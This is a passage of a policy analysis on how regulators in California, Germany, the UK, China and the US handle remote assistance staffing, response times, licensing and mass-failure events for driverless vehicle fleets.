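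California State Senator Dave Cortese's bill SB 1246 proposed the same ratio for driverless passenger services in March 2026. Cortese argued that emergency crews "cannot afford to wait on understaffed remote operators". The California Senate Committee on Transportation's analysis of the bill, *SB 1246* (2026), reported that researchers don't agree on an ideal ratio, with estimates ranging from two vehicles per assistant to 12. Researchers in one recent study favoured five to seven, and warned that performance might suffer during a surge if each person had nine. Their participants monitored simulated vehicles, which probably takes more attention than answering occasional requests, so the ratio may not suit a service like Waymo's.

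In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization*, the free-market think tank Reason Foundation objected that the ratio ignored measures such as requests per hour, trip or mile. It also objected that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, although their work is very different.

Both objections are sound. Cruise said its vehicles were in remote assistance sessions 2% to 4% of the time, so someone covering three of them would be busy for 6% to 12% of a shift. If each vehicle instead needed help 40% of the time, three would produce more work than one person could do, but the company would still comply. A company that halved its vehicles' requests through better software would still have to employ as many people.

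The ratio also does not account for the effect of pooling supervisors. If each vehicle needs a person 10% of the time, then in a fleet of three with one supervisor, about one request in five arrives while that person is busy. In a fleet of 300 with 100 supervisors, almost no requests arrive while all the supervisors are busy, provided that the vehicles need help independently of one another.

Reason Foundation prefers to measure requests per hour or mile, but all seven companies refused to disclose those rates to Senator Markey. Companies can't reasonably expect lawmakers to base staffing rules on rates they keep secret. A ratio needs only a count of vehicles and staff, which an inspector can make in an afternoon.

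A ratio is also most useful when one event makes many vehicles need help at once. During the San Francisco blackout, 829 Waymo vehicles passed through the affected area. If all of them had requested help at the same moment and each request had taken one minute, 70 agents would have needed about 12 minutes to reach the last vehicle. With one agent per three vehicles, 277 agents would have answered every request within three minutes. A limit of three vehicles per person also guarantees that nobody has more than three requests at once, the most that Colley and colleagues considered appropriate.

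This is a good reason to have many people available in an emergency, but not to keep them at their desks all year. Waymo's blackout mark could prevent most of those requests without extra staff.

By July 2026, SB 1246 no longer contained the ratio. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance lists no ratio in its summary of the amended bill (*SB 1246*, 2026). The committee also notes that the bill still defined "autonomous passenger service vehicle", the type of vehicle the ratio had applied to, but never used the term.

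### Leaving the number to the company

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses the testing and commercial use of automated vehicles. The DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to describe how it assigns remote assistance requests and how it decides how many agents to have available at a given time. *Order to Adopt Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* extends this requirement to commercial services. The rules don't specify the coverage a company's method must achieve.

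An earlier draft went further and, according to Heavy Duty Trucking, would have required companies to assess a maximum number of vehicles for their remote staff and report it to the DMV. Each company would in effect have set its own ratio, which the DMV could have compared with the number of people on duty. A description of a method is harder to check, because two inspectors could disagree about whether the company had followed it.

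The final rules give the DMV information that Senator Markey's office couldn't get from every company. Before testing without a driver or starting a commercial service, a company must submit a description of its safety case, the structured argument that its vehicles are acceptably safe. The description must include response times for remote assistance, the average and maximum link latency, and the tests showing that the service works despite that latency. The rules don't set a maximum latency, so the DMV has to judge whether a company's tests are convincing.

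The rules also ended disengagement reports, the source of the request rate in Hampshire and colleagues' plan for a national control centre. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that these reports gave little insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine interventions. Companies now regularly report collisions, miles driven, certain system failures and vehicles stuck in traffic lanes, as well as hard braking during testing. None of these reports counts requests for remote assistance, so the DMV still doesn't regularly receive the figure it would need to calculate a fleet's offered load.

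A second Californian regulator, the Public Utilities Commission, licenses paid robotaxi rides. Its quarterly reports cover matters such as trip start and end points, wheelchair access and miles travelled, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance. They don't cover remote staffing either. The commission is revising its rules. The California Senate Committee on Transportation lists topics for the revision that include privately owned automated vehicles and unaccompanied children, but not the number of remote staff.

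Germany's Road Traffic Act has provided for driverless vehicles since 2021. It requires a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch off the automated system and approve manoeuvres the vehicle proposes. The supervisor doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously, and the law doesn't limit how many vehicles one person may supervise. Instead, the vehicle must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help. A shortage of supervisors should therefore cause delays and blocked roads more often than crashes.

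Germany regulates remote driving separately from remote supervision, under an ordinance that took effect on 1 December 2025 for a five-year trial. This separation fits the difference in workload between the two roles.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates licences for companies that operate vehicles with nobody in charge on board. Licensed operators are responsible for detecting and responding to problems during a journey. The Act sets out this performance duty in outline, and the licensing rules will determine how strict it is. A rule requiring "enough" staff would add little unless it also specified how to measure whether there were enough.

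### Response times

California's clearest performance requirement is about how quickly companies answer calls. Since 1 July 2026, companies seeking or renewing a permit for driverless testing have had to certify that they answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds whenever their vehicles are on the road. The person who answers must know the vehicle's situation. Officials near a vehicle must be able to reach remote staff just as quickly through its two-way voice link. During the blackout, one caller was on the line to Waymo for 53 minutes.

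A company can meet this standard without being able to handle a blackout. Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo that day. Even if all of them had come within three hours and each had taken five minutes to handle, they would have kept less than one person busy on average. A few staff could have answered nearly all of them promptly while hundreds of vehicles still waited for help. The standard would have helped the ambulance and fire crews, who needed particular cars moved, but not the drivers and buses stuck behind the rest.

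The new reports of stuck vehicles have a similar gap. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that a stop counts as a "vehicle immobilization" only if someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Under this definition, at most 63 of Waymo's 1,593 stops during the blackout would have been reportable, because in the others the car eventually drove on by itself.

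Reports on qualifying stops include how long the vehicle was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of the company's vehicles were stuck at once. The reports would be much more useful for judging remote staffing if they covered every stop of more than two minutes in a traffic lane.

The July version of SB 1246 required enough staff to respond immediately to all calls and incidents. No company could guarantee this literally, because even a very large team occasionally has everyone busy. A workable version would specify a response time and the share of requests that staff must answer within it, such as 99% within 30 seconds, measured separately for each hour. An annual average would hide slow responses during a blackout, because it would also include thousands of quiet hours.

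Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1246 on 30 September 2026. According to SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law will require companies to track their response times, report them to the state every quarter, and send a technician when emergency officials ask for one. If a vehicle blocks an ambulance, fire engine or police car for more than 30 minutes after such a request, the fine can reach $10,000 per vehicle.

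The original bill would have required technicians to arrive within ten minutes, a limit Reason Foundation criticised for ignoring geography and traffic. Traffic is a real difficulty because technicians are most likely to be late when stopped robotaxis have already jammed the streets. The final law leaves arrival times to the DMV, which must adopt guidelines by 1 July 2028, according to CalMatters.

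The 30 minutes start only when officials ask for a technician, which an official on hold can't do. The fine is therefore a much stronger incentive combined with the 30-second telephone rule than it would be alone.

### Licences and location

Under the DMV's rules, remote drivers face much stricter requirements than remote assistants:

| Requirement in California | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
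|---|---|---|
| Individual DMV permit | Yes | No |
| Driving licence | Valid, and held for at least three years | Valid |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault injury crash, no drink- or drug-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
| Training for each type of task | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on working hours | Heavy trucks only | No |

The California DMV's draft would have held both roles to the requirements for test drivers, including a clean driving record. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported individual permits for both. Companies objected that the draft didn't match industry standards for these roles, and the DMV changed its definitions to follow SAE's standard J3016.

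Separating the roles makes sense because a remote driver needs driving skill, while an assistant mainly needs judgement about road scenes. But an assistant's wrong answer can still be dangerous, as the school bus error in Austin showed. A clean driving record would not necessarily have prevented that error. Testing how accurately assistants read difficult scenes would be more relevant. The rules require companies to assess whether staff are ready for each type of request, but they don't set a pass mark.

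The working-hours limit allows a remote driver of a heavy truck to drive for up to 11 hours within a 14-hour period. Aurora's remote specialists only advise its trucks, so this limit would not apply to their 12-hour shifts.

Germany's 2022 ordinance required technical supervisors to have a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. That may help a supervisor diagnose a fault, but it is less obviously useful for deciding whether a school bus is showing its stop signals.

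The DMV's rules don't require remote staff to be in the United States. The DMV confirmed to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation that a foreign driving licence is valid, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can keep assisting its cars in California. The first version of SB 1246 would have ended this by requiring all remote staff to work in the United States and hold a Californian licence. Its supporters were worried about connection delays and remote staff not knowing local road rules.

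According to SFCTA's summary of the signed law, the requirements to be in the United States and hold a US licence apply to remote drivers. Waymo, whose overseas staff prompted the proposal, says it has no remote drivers, so it appears to be largely unaffected. The final version fits the evidence on delay better than the proposal did, since delay matters more for driving than for advice. However, it does not address unfamiliarity with local rules, which matters for remote assistants too.

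A licence requirement can also exclude capable people. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that a few of Motional's assistants have no driving licence because of a physical disability. They could not do the same job in California, even if they knew the road rules perfectly. A theory test would address the actual concern, whether assistants know the local rules, and let them keep working.

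In Hickert and colleagues' cooperative merging scheme, supervisors take control of vehicles at highway speed, so in California they would be remote drivers. Each would need a DMV permit and, from July 2028, would have to work in the United States. A company could not have merge supervisors and overseas assistants cover all of each other's work, so it would save less by pooling idle staff.

### Federal proposals in the United States

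The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance when Senator Markey's office published its findings in March 2026. On 31 March, Markey (2026) wrote to NHTSA and asked it to investigate automated vehicle companies' remote operations. He accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup, but he was concerned that companies set their own standards and withhold the information needed to judge them.

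On the same day, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced that he would soon introduce a bill to set standards for link latency, reporting, and the location and qualifications of remote staff. The announcement didn't mention a ratio of staff to vehicles.

NHTSA's November 2026 inquiry into Waymo's school bus recall may examine mistakes by remote assistants, but it covers only one company and one type of incident. Markey had asked for an investigation of the whole industry.

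Reporting is the most useful part of the promised bill because it could give all companies a single definition of a request. A latency limit would be harder to justify for remote assistance, since no research has established how much delay makes advice dangerous. Markey's office argues that standards should be stricter for vehicles with nobody on board than for those with a safety driver, and that distinction would be a sensible basis for any limit.

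### Mass failures and cooperation

Neither China's guidelines nor California's motor vehicle rules require a company to prove that it could handle a set number of vehicles needing help at once, though both come close. China requires operators to have an emergency plan, hold regular drills, and suspend service if they can't guarantee safety. In California, a company's safety case must describe how it tests its incident response plans, for example through simulations or practice runs. A company could satisfy either requirement with a drill involving one crashed car.

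A regulator could ask for a harder test, such as simulating a power cut that affects a third of a company's vehicles in a city on a Friday evening, with only the usual staff on duty. The regulator would record how long the last vehicle waited, how many traffic lanes were blocked and how many answers were wrong. Without the count of wrong answers, staff could pass by answering quickly without looking carefully. The test wouldn't favour any one method, because a company could pass by adding agents, improving its software or suspending service early.

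The California DMV now has suitable penalties for a company that fails to meet requirements. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so in 2023 it had to negotiate a voluntary 50% cut in Cruise's fleet. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, the agency can restrict the size of a fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it operates. If a company had only enough staff for 400 vehicles in a blackout, the DMV could in principle limit its fleet to 400 until it could handle more.

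SB 1246 will also require companies to notify cities and counties when an outage affects their vehicles. The July version defined a fleetwide emergency so broadly that a fault in a few cars could qualify. The California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned that notices about minor incidents could overload emergency staff. A threshold based on the number of vehicles blocking traffic would prevent most of these notices.

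None of these Chinese or Californian rules allows a company to employ fewer supervisors because its vehicles share their paths or make room for one another. China's ratio stays the same however well vehicles cooperate. California's approach is more flexible because a company could include the effect of cooperation when it explains how many agents it needs, but it would have to show that requests had fallen, including at the busiest times.

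California does require one form of information sharing. Emergency officials can send a company a message marking an area to avoid, and the company must, within two minutes, direct its fleet to leave or stay out of that area. If several companies receive the same message, all their vehicles can avoid a fire without exchanging data. During a blackout, such a message would stop more vehicles from arriving, but those already inside the area would still have to cross junctions without working traffic lights to get out.
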